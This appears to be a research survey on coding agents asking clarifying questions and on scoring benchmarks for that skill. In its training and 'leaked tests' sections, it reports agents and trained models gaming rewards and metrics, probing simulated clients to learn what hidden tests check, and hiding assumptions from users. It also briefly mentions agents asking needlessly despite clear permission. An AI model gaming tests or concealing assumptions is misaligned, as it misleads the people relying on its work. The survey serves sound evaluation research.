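A question is wasted if the agent could have found the answer itself or if the user can't answer it. In *Ambig-SWE*'s compulsory condition, Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 questions and Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0, but by the researchers' measure they obtained almost the same amount of new information. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, and many of DeepSeek's questions were about code details that a user reporting a bug wouldn't know.

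An agent also has to use the answer. After the user told it which files to change, Qwen sometimes still searched the project for them.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) provides more evidence that fewer questions can be enough. It describes a model trained to choose relevant questions that users could answer. This model asked 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and both had a success rate of 36.8%.

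An agent can find out what to ask by writing several programs from the same request and comparing how they behave, as the 2024 method ClarifyGPT does. For the order importer, one program might reject the blank price while another counts it as zero, and that difference would identify the question to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and others, ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, while methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary ones. Two programs can easily differ in ways the owner doesn't care about, so *CONTRA* adds a step that filters out questions about those differences.

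### A hundred freelance jobs

Li and colleagues based their 100 tasks on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Each client had paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery from the original request and the messages between client and freelancer. The researchers replaced client accounts and business records with synthetic data, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks.

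The coding agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of project files. It can inspect the files and ask any number of questions, but it can't start building. A client agent drafts each reply from the complete requirements. A supervisor agent checks the draft and sends it back if it is wrong, leaves out something the coding agent asked for, or reveals too much. If the coding agent asks for all the requirements at once, the client asks it to pick a topic.

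When the coding agent decides it knows enough, the researchers copy the conversation into two runs. In one, the agent builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test to count as a success. In the other, it answers questions about what the software should do (512 across all the tasks), and a judge model scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. The runs are separate because an agent that saw a question such as "What happens to orders without a price?" while building would learn that such orders exist.

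| Model | Tasks passed | Score on requirement questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With 100 tasks, the order of the leading models could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 58% to 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% to 72% for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the questions, tests and reference solutions, which may have favoured it despite the reviewers' checks.

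The two scores rise together across the nine models (a correlation of 0.89). That alone doesn't show that understanding the client produces better software, because a stronger model may simply be better at both. Li and colleagues therefore varied what two of the models could learn:

| Model | Information available | Tasks passed | Individual requirements passed | Score on requirement questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
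| GPT-5.6 Luna | No client | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| | Answers to its questions | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No client | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| | Answers to its questions | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| | Complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

These results are the best evidence here that a client's answers improve software. Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. With complete requirements, both of these cheap models passed more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did when it asked its own questions.

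The gain may be smaller for a real client, though. The acceptance tests call each program in a particular way and check for particular fields in its output, and the agent often has to ask for these details. A program that did everything the client wanted could fail because it used a different field name. Some of the jump from 6% to 49% must come from learning such names, which a person trying out the software might not care about.

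The agents also stopped asking too early. They could ask unlimited questions, but the average conversation ended with only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements fully disclosed, depending on the model. An agent can work out some of the rest from the project files, but the large gain from complete requirements suggests that much of what it didn't ask about still mattered.

These results measure how well agents ask questions when told to. The prompt told them to ask the client for missing agreements and to check that the expected inputs and outputs were clear. *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark of clarification, also tells agents to ask when instructions are ambiguous. An agent could score well on both and still never ask a customer questions unless told to.

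### Understanding a requirement but building it wrongly

Li and colleagues tested the models' understanding and their software separately, so they could see at which stage a model failed a requirement. The software met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the model had answered the question about it correctly, and 34% to 68% of the time when it had answered incorrectly.

For each model, 6% to 8% of the 512 requirements had a correct answer but failed their tests. One of these failures, by GPT-5.6 Luna, came from code that resembles a silent fallback. The client wanted the program to raise an error if the historical data was malformed, and to return empty results if the history was valid but empty. The model explained this rule correctly in the question run. In simplified form, its software did this:

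```python
def analyse(history):
    history = list(history)   # an invalid {} becomes a valid []
    if not history:
        return []
```

In Python, `{}` is an empty dictionary, which is the wrong type of data here. The conversion turns it into an empty list, so the program accepts it as a valid empty history and never raises the error. Asking the client another question wouldn't have helped, because the agent already had the rule. It needed a test with an empty dictionary as input.

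The reverse also happened in another task, where the same model's answer didn't mention what a filter should return when nothing matches, but its software correctly returned an empty list. The two runs share a conversation but not their later reasoning, so one can recover a detail that the other leaves out.

### Asking before or during the work

As described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash passed far fewer tasks when they could keep asking questions while they coded than when they had to finish asking first. They also ended up knowing less about the requirements. Luna's score on the requirement questions fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, and Flash's fell from 73.2% to 50.9%. Luna passed 30 tasks only when it had to finish asking first and seven only when it could keep asking. For Flash, the counts were 29 and three. One possible reason is that the agents started coding with questions still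 open, assuming they could ask later, and then never asked.

In the Upwork conversations between human clients and freelancers, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. Nearly a third came up later, and a freelancer who could ask questions only at the start might have missed them. The timestamps don't show when the freelancer began to code.

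In the office sessions run by Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work on average, and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time, because on a different set of short tasks, a missing goal was worth supplying only in the first tenth of the work. On the office tasks, the success rate was 8% to 12% no matter when the missing goal was supplied, and 12% when it was never supplied, so asking sooner would probably not have helped.

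### Users who reveal requirements bit by bit

Some clients explain what they want only after seeing a result they don't like. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a user for 75 tasks from existing benchmarks. The user begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's files after each attempt, and corrects or adds one thing at a time.

Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, while Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%. The model cost per task at least doubled wherever the researchers could measure it. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' staged requirements helped agents, perhaps because each stage was a finished instruction rather than a complaint about earlier work.

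More questions would not have prevented most of these failures. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failed runs, and a run could have several labels. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Questions could have fixed at most the misunderstandings and bad assumptions (14%) and the requirements the user never mentioned (12%), which together made up about a quarter. An agent that keeps a written list of what the user has said might gain more than one that asks more.

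In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how often a simulated user had to correct a coding agent. They rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The simulated user works from what the original developer wanted and intervenes only when the agent's work calls for it. Opus 4.8 needed the fewest corrections per task (1.38) and MiniMax-2.7 the most (2.17). Across seven models, those with higher success rates tended to need fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92).

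Some of that correlation is built in, since an agent whose work is wrong gives the user more to correct. The count also doesn't distinguish a correct guess from an answer the agent asked for, so it is a good measure of the burden on the user but not of whether the agent asks.

### How simulated clients differ from people

The simulated clients in *Ambig-SWE* and in Li and colleagues' experiment are always available, never lose patience and have the full answer in front of them. But the business customers described in the requirements surveys were often busy or undecided. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a supervisor also checked the clients' draft replies and sent back 561 of 4,418. About 300 of those 561 were wrong. Without the supervisor, at least 7% of the replies would have misled the agent, and a real client has nobody to catch such mistakes.

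*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks, playing customers who were booking flights or returning goods through an AI agent. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

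The error doesn't always run in that direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Switching the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

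Both studies concern customer service, where the customer usually knows what they want, but the choice of simulator seems to matter for coding too. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. That is a difference of only six tasks, but GPT-5.5 also sent nearly twice as many messages as Opus 4.7 and inspected the agent's files four to five times as often.

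A simulated user can pass for a human without responding as a real client would. Four people compared simulated conversations from *SWE-Together* with the real ones and mistook the simulated user for the developer in 46% of 312 judgements, which is close to chance. But Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replayed recorded sessions with new agents and found that in 96% of replays, this simulated user let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. Its script was tied to the original session and had no suitable reply when a new agent did something different, so a client like this would leave a wrong guess uncorrected.

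Another simulated user, which received only a list of goals, asked for things too early in 78% of replays. In 70% of replays, one modelled on *SWE-INTERACT* requested work the real user never wanted, and Kim and colleagues' own simulator did so in 52%. Kim and colleagues were promoting their simulator, and a language model labelled the errors.

Testing with a single style of client can also determine which agent looks best. When Kim and colleagues ranked five models, GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened during the work, and fourth on tasks where some did. The two groups had only 35 and 23 tasks. To avoid relying on one style, *SWE-DIVE* (2026) gives its simulated users a range of behaviours taken from recorded sessions.

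### Questions put to real programmers

Sixteen users of coding agents each gave Kim and colleagues one of their sessions, then read how a simulated version of themselves dealt with three other agents. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said their simulated version kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

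*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a small study of what people do when an agent questions them, which none of the work above shows. Aporia is a tool that keeps asking yes-or-no design questions while an agent works, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. It stores each answer as a decision and writes tests for it. Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both tasks involved a web application for managing conference papers.

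With Aporia, a tool built to ask questions, participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions and three times as many decisions overall. Nine of the 14 said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. These programmers often formed a requirement only when asked about it. A simulated client can't show this effect, because its requirements are complete before the agent asks anything. Like these programmers, the shop owner may have no view on blank prices until someone asks.

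The questions also helped people understand what their program did. After each task, participants described the program's rules from memory, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. One participant wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", although the program let them download the papers. Such mismatches were 79% less common with Aporia. The comparison measured understanding, so the software may have been no better.

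Participants reported about the same mental effort with both tools. In earlier trials, people had found open-ended questions tiring and long lists overwhelming, so the designers made the questions easier to handle and had Aporia show five at a time. Still, four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one described them at different moments as "too detailed" and "too obvious". The participants were paid volunteers in a 90-minute session, and developers with their own deadlines may have less patience.

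## How an evaluation can reward asking the right question

An evaluation can reward good questions if it provides a client who answers them, penalizes each question asked, and includes tasks in which the agent should find the answer for itself. Several benchmarks now do part of this. None of those described below also penalizes unnecessary checks in the code, so an agent could ask good questions, fill the program with such checks, and still score well.

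### Why a benchmark without a client rewards guessing

In the earlier example of the shop's order file with a blank price, an agent that has read the request and the repository might estimate a 0.6 probability that the owner wants the file rejected, 0.3 that the owner wants the row skipped, and 0.1 that the owner wants the price counted as zero. These numbers are invented for illustration.

The benchmark's hidden tests check for the behavior the owner wants, but nobody is there to answer the agent's questions. Code that rejects the file passes 60% of the time, and code that counts the price as zero passes 10% of the time. Stopping to ask scores zero, so even the less likely guess is better than asking. A model trained on these scores would learn to guess no matter how unsure it was.

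Making the tests accept any reasonable treatment of a blank doesn't help, because every reasonable guess then passes and asking a question still scores zero. Either way, as *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* points out, an agent that makes a lucky guess gets the same score as one that would have asked to make sure.

Some benchmarks require agents to fill gaps in a request themselves. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) leaves context out of its requests, and the agent has to recover it from the project's files and commit to a "reasonable implicit assumption". This works when the files contain the missing information, but when only the owner can explain a gap, such as a blank price, it rewards the agent for assuming instead of asking, which is the habit that produces silent fallbacks.

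### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose a wrong build costs the owner 60 minutes, including the time to notice and explain the mistake, and answering a question costs 5. The agent should ask when the expected cost of guessing is higher than the cost of the question:

```
chance of a wrong guess × 60 > 5
chance of a wrong guess > 5/60, or about 8%
```

For the blank price, the best guess is wrong 40% of the time. Guessing therefore costs 24 minutes on average, and asking saves 19.

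The threshold for asking depends on how much work a wrong guess would cause. If a wrong guess adds only 20 minutes of work, roughly the difference between early and late fixes in the 171 projects described earlier, the agent should ask when the chance of error exceeds 25%. If it corrupts records that take an eight-hour day to repair, the threshold is about 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the answer removes all doubt. If the owner is unsure too, and the answer lowers the chance of error only from 40% to 35%, asking saves three minutes on average but takes five.

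Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For every question it could ask, it estimates how well it would do on average after hearing the answer. It then subtracts how well it would do by acting at once, and the price of the question. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero. Applied to the shop, with the result in minutes, the rule gives:

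| Question | Chance of error afterwards | Minutes saved | Net of the 5-minute price |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen to an order with no price? | 0% | 24 | 19 |
| Should the program reject the file? | 10% | 18 | 13 |
| Does a blank price mean a free sample? | 30% | 6 | 1 |
| Which font should the report use? | 40% | 0 | −5 |

The open question does best because the agent needs only one answer to know what to do. If the agent asks only whether to reject the file and the owner says no, it still has to choose between skipping the row and counting it as zero.

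Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but none of the tasks involved code. The agent also has to estimate the probabilities itself, so if it is confident in a wrong belief, it will calculate that it has no reason to ask.

### A score with a price on each question

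The same reasoning gives a simple scoring rule:

```
score = 1 if the work passes, otherwise 0
        minus 0.1 for each question
```

An agent that asks about the blank price and then builds what the owner wants scores 0.9, while guessing scores 0.6 on average. If one reading had a 0.95 probability of being right, guessing would score 0.95 on average and asking would still score 0.9, so the agent should guess. Because a question lowers the score by 0.1, asking is better only when it removes more than a 10% chance of failure. If a wrong build counts as 60 minutes, this penalty makes a question equivalent to six minutes.

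The rule works badly for an agent that often fails even when it knows what to build. Suppose it succeeds one time in five with complete requirements. Asking then earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, while guessing earns 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so training would discourage a good question. To avoid this, an evaluation can use only tasks that the agent can complete when it has all the facts, or it can score the agent's understanding separately, as Li and colleagues did with the freelance jobs.

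A flat charge also treats a sensible question and a pointless one alike. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, vary the price:

```
cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability
```

A language model rates both additions, reading effort and avoidability, from 0 to 1. Reading effort is high for a long or confusing message. Avoidability is high if the agent could find the answer itself, doesn't need it, or is asking someone who can't know. The penalty for asking the shop owner what a blank price means would be little more than 1. Asking which columns the file has would bring a penalty of about 2, because the agent can open the file.

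To check these ratings, people compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions and judged which took more effort. Excluding ties, their judgments matched the calculated effort 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to one to three questions on customer-service tasks. The limits cut users' total effort by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions.

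### Tasks in pairs

If every task in a benchmark has something missing, an agent can do well by always asking. To prevent this, an evaluator can build each task twice. In one version only the client knows what a blank price means. In the other, the repository contains a note that explains it. With the 0.1 charge, and an agent that builds correctly whenever it knows the requirement, the average scores are:

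| Agent's habit | Only the client knows | The repository explains it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without looking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Looks, but never asks | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Always asks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Looks, and asks only if necessary | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Staying silent and asking needless questions both lower an agent's score, but an agent that always asks loses only 0.05. Doubling the penalty for asking a question that the repository answers would lower that agent's average score to 0.85.

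Luo and colleagues showed that such pairs are practical for testing precautions. In 89 of ParanoiaEval's 200 pairs, the request is identical and only the repository differs.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) contains 112 pairs, each consisting of an original data-science task and an ambiguous version of it. In one original task, the agent must predict a column named "count". The ambiguous version renames that column "val_1" and adds a plausible decoy named "val_2", and the agent is told only to predict the value. In other pairs, the ambiguous version hides the measure used for scoring. The agent may explore the data and then write either one question of fewer than 50 words or "NONE".

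When they could not ask questions, the five agents built a model for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks. Allowing one question reduced this to between 2% and 24%. Agents were also poor at judging when to ask. When the prompt encouraged questions, they also asked about many tasks that were fully specified. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions about the column tasks, 88% were about style.

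A prompt that discouraged questions worked very well for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the column tasks, where the model asked questions on 94% of the ambiguous versions and none of the complete ones. But on the tasks with a hidden measure, the same prompt reduced Haiku to asking on 5% of the ambiguous versions and two GPT-5.4 models to asking on none. No combination of model and prompt did well on both sets of tasks. A benchmark with only ambiguous tasks would have made a prompt that encouraged questions look best.

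HiL-Bench has no tasks that are clear enough to complete without asking, but it includes a task only if models that couldn't ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time. This rules out tasks that models can often pass by guessing, including those where one reading of an unclear requirement is very likely. HiL-Bench therefore can't show whether an agent knows when a guess is good enough.

### Tests that no single guard can satisfy

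Hidden tests can enforce a particular reading of the requirements only if the agent had a fair chance to learn it. If the agent can ask a client, the evaluator can write a set of tests for each reading and use the set that matches the client's answer. In the shop example, the first set requires an error, the second requires two orders, and the third requires three, so no single way of handling the blank price passes all of them. An agent could add a setting that lets the owner choose, but the tests would run the program with its default, so the agent would still have to pick a reading.

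The tests must check an output that depends on how the code handles the row. Skipping the row and counting its price as zero give the same total sales, so the tests must check something else, such as the average order value.

A procedure in *CONTRA* could catch this mistake. For each possible question, it takes two plausible answers and has a model write three programs for each answer. It runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups give different results on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in a group must agree, so a bug in one program doesn't count as a difference. *CONTRA* uses this procedure to choose questions, but an evaluator could run the hidden tests on the same programs and discard any test that both groups pass.

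The evaluator could also change what the shop owner wants from run to run. If the owner wants rejection in one run and a free sample in the next, a model can't pass by memorising the owner's preference.

### Charging for guards and crediting stated assumptions

The scoring so far doesn't penalize an agent that asks about the blank price and then wraps the whole importer in catch-all handlers, so it needs a small deduction for unnecessary guards. ParanoiaEval's answer cards could serve as a model for this deduction. They can also cover needless questions, because ParanoiaEval already counts asking the user to reconfirm a decision as a violation.

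The deduction should apply only where the evidence clearly shows that a guard is redundant, because some guards that look redundant are useful, such as pytest's old check. In training, applying the deduction to individual decisions would also help, since ForkDPO reduced needless work where a reward for wholly clean runs had failed.

Sometimes nobody is available to answer. The agent should then build the likeliest version and say what it assumed, for example that it rejects files with blank prices and which line to change for a different rule. If that message cuts the cost of a wrong guess from 60 minutes to 20, a wrong but clearly stated assumption deserves about two thirds of a point. In the shop example, the average score would be:

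```
0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.87
```

A stated assumption would then score well above the 0.6 for a silent guess but below the 0.9 for asking, so the credit wouldn't discourage questions when a client is available. On average, stating an assumption takes fewer minutes than asking a question whenever the chance of error is below 5/20, or 25%. For many small gaps in the requirements, it is therefore better to state the assumption in the closing message than to interrupt the client.

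Stoisser and colleagues found that agents flagged the ambiguity in their final answer in at most 4% of runs, even when they had acknowledged it in their reasoning. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real coding sessions, also found that agents rarely signal uncertainty. To earn the credit, a statement should name the specific gap and the choice the agent made. Otherwise an agent could append the same general disclaimer to every answer.

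### Measuring whether agents ask early enough

*ClarEval* measures how completely and how quickly an agent recovers missing information. Its 2,250 tasks come from 750 programming problems, each made ambiguous in three ways: by removing the goal, by removing technical conditions, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one. The main combined measure gives less credit for facts that arrive later:

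```
efficiency-adjusted recall =
    sum of 1 / log2(turn + 1) over the recovered facts
    / number of missing facts
```

A fact recovered in the first turn counts fully, one from the second turn counts 0.63, and one from the third counts 0.5. These are the results for six of the eleven agents:

| Agent | Missing facts recovered | Average turn | Efficiency-adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.72 |
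| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 64.0% | 1.65 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 38.5% | 1.60 | 0.28 |

The two Qwen models recovered almost the same share of facts, but Qwen2.5-Coder asked about them one at a time. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the ambiguous versions of the tasks and 89.0% once it had the missing facts.

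Every *ClarEval* task is ambiguous, though, so an agent is never penalized for assuming that something is missing. The measure also counts turns rather than questions. An agent could put twenty questions in its first message and get a perfect score, leaving the user to work through them.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) uses the same discount for late questions on 419 ambiguous tasks, but it compares the agent's score with the best possible score for the number of turns it took. An agent that asks one of three necessary questions and then stops therefore gets a perfect score. A second measure, which compares the number of rounds with the number needed, is meant to catch this. But it doesn't depend on what the agent asked, so an agent that asks the right number of useless questions also gets a perfect score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest of the models tested on the first measure, with 0.30 out of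 1, and GPT-5 scored 0.21.

Precision and recall are harder to game. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about. *CONTRA* reports both on the same 419 tasks plus 80 complete ones, where any question lowers precision. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to ask, 59% of its questions targeted a real gap, but it asked about only 15% of the gaps. When *CONTRA* chose the questions, precision fell to 50% and recall rose to 37%.

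### Training a model to ask, and how it can cheat

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to write questions for a separate coding agent. They rewarded it for four properties of its questions, checked in order, rather than for the agent's success, which would have required running the whole repair for every set of questions. A set that fails one check earns nothing from that check or any later one.

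| How a model could cheat | Example | Check that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for something the report already says | The exit code, when the report gives it | Is the answer missing from the report? |
| Ask the same questions about every problem | "Which version are you using?" | Do the questions differ between problems? |
| Ask for something the user can't know | The internal order in which components run | Does the complete report contain the answer? |
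| Ask easy questions that don't matter | A link to documentation | How much does this kind of information affect success? |

The order of the checks matters because a user can easily answer a question whose answer is already in the report. Without the first check, such a question would score well on the third.

On 250 incomplete problem reports, the coding agent achieved these results:

| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
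|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reward training | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the check that users can answer | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the check on importance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI with all four checks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three problems. Removing the check that users can answer a question eliminated nearly all the benefit of reward training. Even with all four checks, only 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the complete report.

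The check on importance would be a poor guide for the shop. It gives the highest weight (0.34) to error messages and similar evidence, because these helped most with bug repairs. Expected behaviour, which includes how to handle a blank price, gets only 0.105. An evaluation of new features would need its own weights.

HiL-Bench trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a simpler reward. Each question earned 0.3 if it identified a real gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated, and the model received a final bonus based on the share of gaps it had found. Training on 120 tasks improved the model's questions and increased the share of tasks it finished. Some of the improvement carried over from database queries to software repair and vice versa.

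Because this reward is given for asking, a model could collect it without using the answers. It also makes a question worth trying whenever the chance of finding a gap exceeds 25%, and the bonus lowers that threshold further. Subtracting a penalty from the final result avoids both problems, but it gives the model less information about which question helped.

HiL-Bench's score is stricter because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. If a task has five gaps and the agent finds four by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, and the score is 14.5%.

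### When the project knows more than the user

If the client in an evaluation knows everything, agents could learn to ask questions instead of investigating. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where the user doesn't know some requirements but the project's code and records reveal them.

In one task, payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. In those cases, a plain retry charges the customer twice. Unless the agent reads the logs, the guard it builds will be the wrong one. Asking the user whether the payment went through wouldn't help, because the user believes it didn't.

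The benchmark has 64 tasks with five requirements each, and each task comes with a partial and a complete instruction. Eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when given the complete instructions. Their first-attempt success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Writing a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

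The researchers examined 100 failed runs and found that 72 involved mishandled evidence. In 21, the agent never fixed a problem that its own check had displayed. Asking more questions would have helped little in these runs.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 sessions from *SWE-chat*. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the task turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have come from the project itself. If that is typical, a realistic evaluation should let the agent fill roughly half the gaps by looking in the project.

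### Shifted responsibility, leaked tests and costly interruptions

An agent that benefits from asking might hand every decision to the user, so that any mistake becomes the user's fault. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes complaints about agents that went ahead without checking, but also one about an agent that still asked when it had the files, clear instructions and permission to edit. Under the scoring rule above, the agent gains from a question only if the answer makes the work more likely to pass. The client can also reply "you decide" when the owner wouldn't care, in which case the agent loses 0.1 points and still has to make the choice itself.

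Agents might also use questions to find out what the tests check. A simulated client that has seen the tests could easily reveal an expected field name or error message. Even a little information may steer an agent. *Building to the Test* (2026) gave agents only the names and results of 222 hidden tests, and its subtitle says that agents "Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested".

The best protection is a client that knows the owner's wishes and has never seen the tests. HiL-Bench's client can return only facts from a fixed list, and it answers anything else with "irrelevant question". Stoisser and colleagues' client refuses requests outside its subject. But an agent can conclude from a refusal that the point isn't one of the planted gaps. The penalty for each question limits how much of this probing is worthwhile.

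No single penalty for asking a question suits everyone, since losing five minutes may matter little to a shop owner on a quiet afternoon and a lot to a programmer tracing a difficult bug. The developers surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how independently an agent works, didn't want the same level of control in every situation. Zhang and colleagues therefore report task reward and the penalty for questions separately, along with the penalty at which two agents would be equally good. For the blank price, asking and guessing are equally good at a penalty of 0.4, so asking is better for anyone who considers an interruption equivalent to losing less than 24 minutes. An evaluator could also tell the agent the penalty at the start of each task and see whether it asks less when the penalty is high.

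### Specifications and prototypes instead of questions

There may be more efficient ways to find out what someone wants than asking questions. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) argues that developers should specify part of a program's structure as well as its behaviour. Its example is NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. Covering every edge case of NumPy's indexing rules would take many examples, but most of those cases follow from one decision about how arrays use memory. The shop owner could likewise decide that the importer must never change or invent a value. That rule would exclude the zero and settle many other cases, though it wouldn't determine whether to skip the row or reject the file.

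A quick prototype can help people who don't know what they want until they see it. The agent could build all three importers and show the owner the three reports side by side. TiCoder, an earlier method that *CONTRA* describes, similarly shows users generated tests and uses their reactions to rank candidate programs.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user saw what went wrong after each failed attempt and revised the instruction, but the agents still did worse than with complete instructions. After four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate had risen from 10.9% to 29.7%, compared with 64.1% with complete instructions. Kimi K3's had risen from 21.9% to 59.4%, compared with 75.0%. Agents often fixed the particular failure the user reported but missed the rule behind it.

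An evaluation could avoid favouring any of these methods in advance by counting all the time a person spends, whether on writing a specification, answering a question, comparing prototypes or correcting a wrong guess. If the owner needs three minutes to compare the three reports and five to answer a question, the agent that builds the prototypes should score higher.
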